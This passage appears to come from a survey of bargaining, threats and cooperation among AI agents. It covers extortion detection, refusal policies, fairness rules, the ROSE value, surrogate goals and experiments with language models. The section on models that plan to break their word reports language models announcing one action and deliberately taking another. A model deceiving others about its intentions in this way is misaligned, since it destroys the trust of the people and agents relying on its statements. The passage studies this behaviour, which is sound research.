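- Is it bound to carry out the threat, by any of the commitment devices described earlier?

Whether to give in to a threat depends partly on whether the agent making it would carry it out. Suppose a plaintiff has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100, and a trial would cost each side 20. The plaintiff demands 15 to settle. The defendant expects to lose 30 in court and would rather pay. But the plaintiff would lose 10 on average by suing and has no reason to do so if the defendant refuses, so the threat is empty.

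Now suppose the plaintiff has already paid his lawyer 15 of the 20 and cannot get it back. Going to court would cost him only 5 more and bring him 10 on average, so he would go ahead. The payment makes his threat credible, even though his claim is no stronger than before. A defendant who knew how strong the claim was but didn't know about the payment would misjudge the threat.

### Where the evidence comes from

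**Conduct.** After enough rounds, an observer can estimate the four probabilities in the table and check whether they fit an extortioner. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a player's observed conduct is from the nearest extortionate strategy. With the payoffs used here, a strategy that looks only at the last round is extortionate if its first probability equals the sum of the second and third, that sum is below 1, and the fourth is zero. The example above fits, since 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.5. Tit-for-tat does not quite qualify, because its sum is exactly 1.

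A short record of play can mislead. From 20 rounds, Knight and colleagues estimated one extortioner's second probability at 1/5 when it was really 1/2, and the estimates together did not fit an extortioner. A victim that always cooperates also never learns how the other player responds to a defection, so it sees only half of the strategy. Lin and colleagues note that learning agents keep updating their policies, so older observations may describe a policy that no longer exists. Each agent is also trying to predict what the others predict about it.

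**Reputation.** Reports from others add evidence about an agent, but the agent may treat them differently from you. In a tournament of 204 strategies run by Knight and colleagues, the highest scorers extorted some weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, so a strong player's honest recommendation would have been of little use to a weak one. Plain extortion did badly. One strategy with an extortion factor of 2 outscored its opponent in 85 per cent of its matches but came 200th overall, because it spent about two-thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. A later section covers how well reputation systems work among language models.

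Inspecting an agent's program or planning records may show how it would respond to events that have not happened yet. This is especially useful for identifying agents that make threats, because a successful threat is never carried out and so leaves little trace in the agent's behavior. But it is hard to prove which program an agent is running, and to predict what a neural network will do.

**Simulation.** An agent that can run a copy of another agent can test its responses directly. Suppose Row moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can run Column's program before choosing, which reduces Row's payoff by k. If the program would cooperate in response to cooperation, Row cooperates, so Row gets 2 − k and Column gets 2. Otherwise, Row defects, so Row gets 1 − k and Column gets 1.

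Row's ability to check Column's program does not guarantee cooperation. If the program always repaid cooperation, Row would save the cost of checking by not doing it, and Column could then profit by defecting. When the cost of checking, k, is below 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which Row checks half the time and otherwise cooperates without checking, while Column submits a program that betrays Row with probability k. With k = 0.1, Row averages 1.8 and Column 2, compared with 1 each if Row could not check.

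An agent's ability to simulate others can also invite threats that would not otherwise work. In Chicken, if Column knows that Row will run Column's program before choosing, Column can submit a program that always goes straight, which works like visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Row would be safer if Column knew that Row could not run its program.

### How much a defection proves

Suppose that one in five partners is an extortioner and the rest are cooperative. After a round of mutual cooperation, an extortioner defects with probability 0.2, as in the table, while a cooperative partner defects only by mistake, with probability 0.05. An extortioner is therefore four times as likely to defect, but cooperative partners are four times as common, so a single unprovoked defection is equally likely to come from either type.

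Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds that the partner is an extortioner start at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. One unprovoked defection raises them to 1 to 1, or 0.5, and a second raises them to 4 to 1, or 0.8. Among 100 partners, the first defection would come from about four of the 20 extortioners and four of the 80 cooperators, so anyone who acted on it would accuse as many cooperators as extortioners.

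Peaceful rounds count as evidence too. Each round in which the partner could have defected without provocation but did not multiplies the odds that it is an extortioner by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. Two defections in ten such opportunities therefore leave the probability at about 0.5. An observer who remembers only the defections will be too suspicious and put it at 0.8. If the partner really is an extortioner, the observer needs about 30 opportunities on average to become 95 per cent sure of it.

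How sure an agent needs to be that its partner is an extortioner depends on how much it would lose from each kind of mistake. If it loses F by treating a cooperator as an extortioner and M by failing to recognise an extortioner, responding is worthwhile once the probability that the partner is an extortioner exceeds F/(F + M). If F is four times M, the threshold is 0.8. F can be large because a wrongly accused partner may see the response as an unprovoked attack and retaliate, which is one reason for forgiving some defections, as discussed earlier.

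The calculation relies on rates that are hard to know. If only one partner in fifty were an extortioner, two defections would raise the probability that a partner is one to only about 0.25. Accidental defections may also come in clusters. A software fault that causes one may soon cause another, and the second is then much weaker evidence of extortion than the calculation assumes.

### Mimicry

An extortioner that knows how others identify it can adapt. It could cooperate with probability 0.95 after mutual cooperation, so that its unprovoked defections are exactly as common as a cooperator's mistakes. If it also changes its probability of cooperating to 0.825 after rounds where only the victim defected, and to 0.125 after rounds where only the extortioner defected, it still gets three times the victim's surplus. Against a victim that always cooperates, it earns as much as before.

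Once this extortioner defects, it keeps defecting for eight rounds on average, whereas the original averaged two. A cooperator that defected by mistake would normally cooperate again straight away. An observer should therefore look at how a partner behaves after a defection, as well as how often it starts one.

Players can also pretend to be firm. In 2000 the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published a model of bargaining in which each side may be committed to its demand or only pretending to be. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) summarises this model and extends it to disputes that may end in court, arbitration or war. It calls a player "justified" if it never accepts less than it demanded, and "unjustified" if it would accept less but gains when the other player believes it would not.

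Suppose each side demands 0.6 of a pie, and the pie's value to each falls by 10 per cent per period until they agree. A player who concedes at once gets 0.4. Waiting loses it about 0.04 per period, but it gains 0.2 if the other side concedes first. For an unjustified player to be willing to wait, the other side must therefore concede at a rate of 0.2 per period. Since only unjustified players concede, the longer a player holds out, the more likely the other side thinks it is that the player is justified. If each side starts by assigning a probability of 0.1 to the other being justified, that probability reaches 1 after about 11.5 periods, by which time all unjustified players have conceded.

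An unjustified player's expected payoff is no higher than the 0.4 it could have had immediately. The other side learns only gradually whether the player is justified, and the main drawback is the delay.

Going to court can speed this up or confuse it further. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a justified player issues an ultimatum whenever it can, so failing to issue one may count against a player. An unjustified player therefore sometimes bluffs by issuing an ultimatum too. Being able to bluff may benefit it only if its initial reputation is neither very good nor very bad. Outsiders rarely find out who was bluffing, because most civil lawsuits are resolved before trial (97 per cent, according to a figure Ekmekci and Zhang cite).

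Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used simulated evolution to train strategies that developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which they recognise their own kind. This helped them resist invasion by other strategies. But a rival could learn to copy a handshake, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that any advantage from recognising opponents will be short-lived, because opponents will evolve to counteract it. A signal is more reliable if imitating it would lower an extortioner's payoff, as a long period of giving up chances to exploit others would.

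### Language models that plan to break their word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked for evidence of dishonesty in what language models write before they act. Groups of five models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately wrote what it intended to do, publicly announced an action, and then acted. It then saw everyone's actions and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. Unlike in the one-shot study described earlier, the models chose their own announcements.

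How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game, so its record in one kind of game would have been a poor guide to its honesty in another. When all five players were the same model, GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order an expensive meal. It did so 15.3 per cent of the time in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent.

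In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the departures from what they had announced were already in the private plan, so anyone able to read the plans could have predicted them. But in a game where one player has to volunteer for the group's benefit, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its departures, so someone reading its plans would have missed nearly all of them.

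Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reveal what led a model to act as it did. They may also have encouraged planned deception by telling each model to maximise its own outcome, asking separately what it would do and what it would say, and showing it its private plan again before the final choice. Models might also write different plans if they were told that others would read them.

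Broken announcements are not always harmful either. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama models usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. All of them did better than if they had kept their word. Groups of GPT-5.2 models broke their announcements about as often, so the rate of lying alone would not have distinguished them from the Llama groups. But they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and got only the payoff for mutual defection.

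Early behaviour could also mislead. In the same game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, then learned to announce the expensive one truthfully. Their trust scores, which measured how well the models could predict each other, rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, even though they were still defecting in every round.

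Llama did badly among other models because it tended to act as though their announcements were sincere. One Llama playing the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 models averaged 0.82 per round when it announced first, while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude models, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten because Llama, although it saw after each round who had broken their word, did not change its play enough to protect itself.

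## Responding to threats without making them profitable

Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 from a target. Making the threat costs the blackmailer 1, and carrying it out would cost the blackmailer another 5 and the target 50. If the target pays with probability q, and the blackmailer always carries out a threat that fails, the blackmailer's expected gain is 10q − 5(1 − q) − 1, which is positive only when q is above 0.4. The blackmailer would lose 6 by threatening a target that never pays, so a blackmailer that knew this would not make the threat.

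A target that waits for a threat and then picks the smaller loss will never refuse, because paying 10 is better than losing 50. Refusing makes sense only as a policy that affects who makes threats. Some theorists think a rational agent should always choose by policy. Under updateless decision theory, an agent works out the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe, and follows that rule even when breaking it would leave it better off at the time. Other agents need a commitment device to make their refusal credible.

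The value of always refusing depends on the fraction f of potential blackmailers who would go ahead whatever the target's policy. For each potential blackmailer, a target that always refuses loses 50f on average and a target that always pays loses 10, so refusing is better when f is below one in five.

### When refusal deters

A policy of never paying deters threats only if others know about it. The target also needs to see what the other side is doing. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) models a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. The players sometimes fight even though each knows the other's preferences, and noisier observation makes a fight more likely. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same signal of what the claimant took, but deterrence may be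 impossible when only the responder sees it.

Refusing to give in to a threat also works only if the threatener responds to incentives. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because refusing to swerve won't reduce the number of boulders. Similarly, refusal won't deter a bank that will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying. The bank is only giving a warning, and a borrower who treats it as a threat and refuses to pay will lose the house.

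A threatener who cannot respond to the target's policy may have been put in that position by someone who can. For example, a company may staff its complaints desk with employees who have no authority to offer refunds. Those employees cannot respond to a customer's policy of refusing bad terms, but the company can.

A policy of refusing threats may also come too late. If the blackmailer has already bound itself to carry out the threat, refusing brings on the harm and can deter only other blackmailers. Supporters of refusal reply that a blackmailer will try to predict the target's response before binding itself, and will not bind itself if it predicts a refusal. This reply fails if the blackmailer commits before thinking about the target, as agents may do in a commitment race.

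### The threatener can ignore the target's policy too

The target hopes that refusing no matter what will give the blackmailer a reason to back off. A more basic objection is that the blackmailer can likewise decide to threaten whatever the target's policy is, which gives the target a reason to pay. In the table, the first number is the blackmailer's payoff.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays only blackmailers that ignore its policy |
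|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer threatens only if the target would pay it** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Blackmailer threatens regardless** | −6, −50 | 9, −10 |

The top left and bottom right cells are both equilibria. As in Chicken, each side wants the other to be the one that adapts, and both lose if neither does. The argument for refusal shows that an equilibrium without threats exists, but not that the agents will reach it.

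Supporters of refusal can argue that potential targets have a common interest in making threats unprofitable, so they might agree to refuse together. But the blackmailer can look for targets that are likely to give in, and in this example a clash harms it much less than it harms the target. Which side has the advantage depends on the case.

Refusing may also provoke retaliation. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that threateners have a reason to punish agents who adopt a policy that makes threats less profitable, to discourage others from adopting it. He does not consider this objection decisive.

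Refusing all threats would also go too far, because some threats protect cooperation. The agent has to decide which demands are unfair, and the other side may sincerely disagree.

### Accepting unfair deals some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for a way to respond to such disagreements without rewarding unfair demands. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

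Suppose the second program insists on defecting in one round while the first cooperates in all four. The first would get 9 and the second 14. The first does better with 9 than with the 8 it would get by refusing, but if it were known to accept this deal, other programs would soon offer it nothing better.

Suppose the second program considers 11 for the first and 13 for itself fair. The first could agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the second. Both do better than 8, but the second gets less than the 12 it would get from the equal split, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. An agent could prepare a list of deals to fall back on, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98.

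One commenter suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. The first program would then get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But a program's own idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff. Another commenter objected that a slightly spiteful program could therefore lower the other's payoff without lowering its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that asks for more gets less, so it has a reason to keep its demands reasonable.

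In a later version of the idea, the responder randomizes. Suppose the responder in an Ultimatum Game over 10 units considers 5 each fair. If the proposer tries to keep more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5 divided by the amount the proposer would keep. An offer of 4 would leave the proposer 6, so the responder accepts it a little less than 5/6 of the time, and the proposer averages a little less than 5.

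| Offer to the responder | Proposer would keep | Upper limit on the chance of accepting | Responder's average at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 100% | 5.00 |
| **4** | 6 | 83% | 3.33 |
| **3** | 7 | 71% | 2.14 |
| **1** | 9 | 56% | 0.56 |

Accepting more often than this would make the unfair offer profitable. Refusing every offer below 5 would also discourage unfair offers, but if a proposer made an honest mistake, both players would get nothing. The probability of accepting should fall a little further below the limit for worse offers, so that the proposer does worse on average the more it tries to keep.

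The two sides lose more under this rule when they disagree strongly. Suppose each side thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units. The proposer offers 4, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should get only 4, accepts a little less than 4/6 of the time. Together they average about 6.7 units. If each thinks it deserves 9, the responder accepts about one time in nine, and together they average about 1.1 units.

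An agent whose offers are often refused could revise its idea of fairness, but others could exploit this by refusing reasonable offers until it did. If it never revises, it may keep losing deals over honest disagreements about what is fair. It could safely change its mind in response to good arguments, if it can tell them from bargaining tactics.

Accepting an offer of 4 only 5/6 of the time doesn't deter a proposer who can take a rejected offer to one responder after another without losing anything, because that proposer will eventually keep 6. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that a seller gains nothing by offering a buyer fewer goods at an unfairly low price if the buyer can get the same offer next door.

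### Yielding most of the time in Chicken

The same method works in Chicken. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2, halfway between 5 and −1. Suppose one driver considers this fair, but its opponent has committed to going straight. If the driver swerves with probability p, the opponent averages 5p − 100(1 − p). This is less than 2 when p is below 102/105, or about 0.971.

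At p = 0.97, the opponent averages 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The driver averages −0.97 − 3 = −3.97. Always swerving would have given the driver −1, so the policy lowers its average payoff by almost 3 when it meets an opponent that has committed anyway. Never swerving would have lowered it by 99.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many opponents the policy deters. Suppose a fraction f commit regardless, and the rest accept the coin toss if they know they won't gain by committing. A driver who swerves 97 per cent of the time then gets an average payoff of 2(1 − f) − 3.97f. Suppose also that everyone commits against a driver who always swerves. Swerving 97 per cent of the time is then better than always swerving if f is below about one half, while never swerving is better than always swerving only if f is below about 3 per cent.

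The driver therefore loses much less with partial refusal than with total refusal when some threateners cannot be deterred. But the driver must know the opponent's payoffs fairly well to choose a probability of swerving that makes threats unprofitable. If the opponent would lose only 50 in a crash, swerving 97 per cent of the time would give it an expected payoff of 3.35, and the threat would be profitable. The driver would have to lower p to below about 0.945 to prevent this.

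The driver must also be able to commit to the random choice. When its random number generator picks "go straight", it would rather swerve, and an opponent who expects it to swerve anyway won't be deterred. As with brinkmanship, the risk of a crash also adds up, reaching about 26 per cent over ten such confrontations.

### The ROSE value

All these rules start from an idea of what is fair, which may itself reward threats. Many bargaining solutions start from what each side would get if talks failed, then divide the gain from an agreement. A player can then improve its share by finding ways to make failure worse for the other. The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), a bargaining solution from 2022, is designed to remove most of this advantage. It assumes that players can pay each other and measure their payoffs in money.

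Suppose Bob can choose one of three actions, and all Alice can do is pay him.

| Bob's action | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Work for himself** | 4 | 0 |
| **Help Alice** | 2 | 6 |
| **Damage Alice's property** | 3 | −10 |

Helping brings the largest total payoff, 8. An older solution, the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), starts from a hypothetical fight in which each player tries to maximise the difference between their own payoff and the other's. In that fight, Bob would damage Alice's property, which would put him 13 ahead of her and bring their total to −7. Helping would raise the total by 15, which they split equally, so Bob ends up with 10.5 and Alice with −2.5. If Bob could not damage her property, the same method would give him 6 and Alice 2. Being able to do damage therefore gains him 4.5, even though he would never choose to do it for its own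 sake.

The ROSE value is instead based on what Bob would do if he were just looking after himself, which is to work for himself and get 4. Alice pays him 2 (plus a trivial amount) to help her, so each gets 4. Bob would get no more even if he could do 1,000 units of damage.

When both players can act, the method works as follows:

1. One player, chosen at random, leads and picks a move. It expects the other to reply selfishly, and pays it just enough to give the reply with the highest total instead.
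2. The other player works out what the leader could get in this way. It offers the leader that amount to join in whatever brings the highest total overall, and keeps the rest.
3. Each player's ROSE value is its average over the two possible leaders.

In Chicken, the leader goes straight and gets 5, and the other swerves and gets −1. Averaging over the two orders gives each driver 2, the same as the coin toss. With more players, the method averages over every possible order.

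For games like the one between Alice and Bob, the ROSE value is provably the only solution that meets five conditions: players get at least what they could guarantee themselves, they waste nothing, duplicate actions make no difference, Bob never loses by gaining an extra option, and his ability to harm Alice at no cost to himself doesn't affect the result. For games with any number of players, there are also proofs that the payoffs add up to the highest possible total, that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, and that giving everyone buttons to destroy each other's payoffs changes nothing. However, there is no equally simple proof for the general case that no other solution would do.

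The buttons in these proofs reduce the victim's payoff by the same amount whatever the victim does. A player can still gain from conditional threats, which lower the victim's payoff from every option except those that suit the threatener. But the gain depends on how much the threat would benefit the threatener, not on how much it would hurt the victim. If a threat would raise the threatener's payoff by 10 and lower the victim's by 100, the victim gives up about 10 to avoid it.

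The ROSE value can also give results that seem unfair. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that only Alice wants. The baker's best selfish payoff is now zero, so Alice needs to pay only a cent, however much the ingredients cost. As in the hold-up experiment described earlier, whoever invests first needs a promise, so the baker can avoid this outcome by agreeing a price with Alice before baking.

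It is also unclear why self-interested agents would adopt this solution, since no account of how they choose implies it. It is more useful as a possible standard of fairness, which an agent could defend by partial refusal.

### Surrogate goals

An agent that cannot prevent threats may still be able to reduce the harm from failed threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threateners target something its principal does not care about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to Baumann's 2017 article.

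Baumann gives the example of Alice, who cares about money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also badly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the threatener makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

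The blackmailer from the start of this section shows how much a surrogate goal can reduce the target's losses. Suppose the target's agent pays 60 per cent of the time. The threat is then worth 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 to the blackmailer, and the target loses an expected 6 in payments and 20 in harm. If the agent responds in exactly the same way when the blackmailer threatens to burn 5 of its own money, the threat is still worth 3 to the blackmailer, but the target loses only the 6 in payments. Because the target still pays, it needs other defences against extortion as well as a surrogate goal.

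This works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. If it thinks the change is a trick, it will threaten the original goal as before. Alice is then no worse off than if she had done nothing, since she still cares about her life. But once she has adopted the surrogate goal, she has reason to hide it, because others could use it against her. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. Other agents might be able to check that the system has the goal by simulating it.

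The threatener also needs to do about as well by threatening the surrogate goal as by threatening the original one. If the agent paid only half the time when the blackmailer threatened to burn money, that threat would be worth 1.5 instead of 3, and the blackmailer would go back to threatening real harm. If the agent paid more often, threats would become more profitable and attract more blackmailers.

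Even when both threats are worth the same to the blackmailer, it has no reason to pick the harmless one, which targets the surrogate goal. The agent could give it a reason by giving in slightly less often to threats against the original goal. If the agent refused those threats one percentage point more often, they would be worth 2.85, and the blackmailer would prefer to threaten the surrogate goal. But the principal would then suffer more often from threateners who ignore the surrogate goal.

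Private information makes this balance harder to find. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers threateners who know better than the target what carrying out each kind of threat would cost them, for example because of how third parties would react. Suppose that, for half of the blackmailers, carrying out the surrogate threat would cost 8 instead of 5. If the agent pays 60 per cent of the time, the surrogate threat is worth only 1.8 to them, so they still threaten real harm. To get them to switch to the surrogate threat, the agent would have to pay two-thirds of the time, but that would make the surrogate threat worth 4 to the other half, so no single probability keeps both groups indifferent.

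The surrogate goal should also not change the agent's other behaviour. Platinum spheres of exactly that size almost never occur, so Alice can normally ignore them. The goal could instead become active only when somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

Threateners may also target the surrogate goal and the original goal together. If Alice dislikes the sphere equally whatever its size, someone who wants to put more pressure on her may threaten to kill her as well as make the sphere. Baumann suggests making her dislike of the sphere grow with its size, so that the threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one. When there are several targets, they need to coordinate their surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives all want her to live but have chosen different surrogate goals, a threat to her life puts pressure on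 the whole family, whereas a threat to make her sphere affects only her.

Yudkowsky, who proposed a similar idea independently, objected that the modified agent would not want to stay as it is. Since Alice now really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to drop it. Baumann replies that she could commit to making no further changes, though he admits it's not clear how. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

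### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have played, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened.

Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, and each demands either 4 or 6. If both demand 4, they split the remaining 2 and get 5 each. If one demands 6 and the other 4, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 6, they fight and get nothing.

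*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes "renegotiation" for agents that act through programs. Each program keeps its usual demand but adds an instruction for when the two demands clash. If the two instructions are compatible, the programs replace the conflict with an outcome that is better for both agents. Neither agent can end up worse off than it would with the same two programs without renegotiation.

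However, renegotiation may affect which demands the developers choose. Let q be the probability that the other agent demands 6. Without renegotiation, demanding 6 is better than demanding 4 when q is below 1/5. If renegotiation gives each agent 3 instead of nothing after a clash, demanding 6 is better whenever q is below 1/2. Developers who know that the fight won't happen may therefore write greedier programs. The comparison between fixed pairs of programs doesn't rule this out.

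Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, address this by improving the outcomes while keeping the incentives in proportion. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would always rather swerve than concede, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume it never concedes.

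The players agree to play a "token game" first. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement determines what they then do in the real game.

| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

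The agreement uses the option to concede, which gives the players a total of 8. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff equals half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the difference between any two payoffs, so each player's incentives stay in the same proportion. If the other player dares, for example, swerving used to be better than daring by 10 and is now better by 5. Removing the crash entirely would save more, but it would also make daring more attractive.

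Each player can accept the token agreement without changing its expectations, because no outcome leaves it worse off than it would be without the agreement. A fixed division would not always be acceptable to both. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and will refuse anything less, but they have at most 8 to share.

The argument assumes that the players will play the token game as they would have played the original. This is plausible for agents that care only about relative incentives, but people might dare more often because a crash sounds less terrible. The players must also be able to make binding joint commitments, which is difficult, as discussed in earlier sections.

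Such agreements may be widely available when players can make binding commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that even the ability to destroy some of one's own payoff can help, because it can stop one player's payoff from rising in a way that would upset the incentives. If the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the token game ends, a safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly any game that isn't purely a conflict over a fixed total. In randomly generated games, payments between the players made these improvements considerably larger and more common than earlier methods had.

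### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. It uses 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the version with the real threat, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the version with the surrogate threat. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

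In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore gave the models detailed instructions before the test on when to give in and when to ignore a threat. The results measure how well a method copies the instructed behaviour, not how language models normally respond to threats.

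The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- In the three-step method, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the corresponding real threat in a fresh context, then responded to the translation in another.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned (further trained on examples) to do the translation.
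- The last method fine-tuned a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to real ones.

If the first two steps of the three-step method work perfectly, the model must respond as it would to the real threat, because nothing tells it that the threat was a surrogate. With a single prompt, the model has the information that no real harm will follow, so it might refuse more often.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured the difference between the model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the real one. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. The ranking was the same for all the language models tested. On real threats, fine-tuning and the three-step method caused no detectable change, but the simple prompt performed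 poorly.

The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios to look for side effects. In these, someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat, such as an artist burning banknotes in protest. A model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste effort trying to stop the burning.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| **Three-step method** | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
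| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | a little over 5% |
| **Fine-tuning** | 9% |
| **Simple prompt, without written reasoning** | over 10% |

These figures are rough conversions from squared errors. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus's scores fell a lot, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's did not. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

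The ranking of the two best methods is less certain than it looks. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. When they used the same model for the three-step method, it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may handle both the prompt and the translation better.

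The experiment also tests only whether an agent responds in the same way to both kinds of threat, not whether a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart. A business owner threatened with negative advertising might instead run positive advertisements, which has no clear equivalent when the threat is to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would test the threatener's incentives.

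## Rewards and why to offer them first

Paying agents to cooperate gives them a reason to do so, which refusing threats alone does not. Unlike a threat, though, a reward costs money whenever it works. The advice to offer rewards "first" can mean two things, which rely on different assumptions.

The advice to offer rewards first can mean using rewards early and sanctions later. When few agents cooperate, there are few to pay, and a reward gives nobody a reason to retaliate. The weak point is the assumption that whoever pays can later replace rewards with sanctions without losing the cooperation they bought.

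Offering rewards first can also mean serving agents known to cooperate before any agent that makes threats, so that threats bring no advantage. This assumes that one can tell the two kinds of agent apart and can withstand whatever the threatening agents do while they wait.

### What rewards and fines cost

Suppose three players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pool. Each contribution returns 1/2 to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributes therefore ends up 1/2 worse off than by not contributing, whatever the others do. But if all three contribute, each gets back 3/2 and ends up 1/2 better off than if nobody had contributed. Economists call this a public-goods game, and it extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups.

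An authority can make contributing the dominant strategy by paying each contributor a little more than 1/2, or by fining each non-contributor a little more than 1/2. The table rounds both amounts to 1/2. It assumes that a fine brings in no money and costs the authority as much as it costs the player.

| Contributors | Players' total gain from the pool | Cost of rewards | Cost of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
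| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **3** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Rewarding one contributor costs little. Rewarding three costs 1.5 a round, which equals the whole gain from cooperation, and the authority has to keep paying. Fines are expensive at the start, but once everyone contributes, the only cost is watching for defectors.

In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1984) concludes that rewards are more efficient when few people need to cooperate, and punishments when nearly everyone does. She gives the example of an arts fund that needs donations from only 5 per cent of the population. It can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95 per cent would be absurd. A strike needs almost everyone, so threatening strike-breakers is more efficient.

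Oliver tested this with 54 groups of four people. Each group could share a prize if all four cooperated, but a fifth, stronger player could tempt any one of them away with a better offer. If the prize is 100 points, each of the four gets 25 by cooperating, and the stronger player can offer one of them almost 100. An incentive therefore has to be worth about 75 to keep that person in the group. Rewarding all four would take 300 points, three times the prize, while a punishment of 75 is needed only if someone defects. As she predicted, punishments significantly increased cooperation and rewards did not. But in many groups, people who could punish one another began to retaliate.

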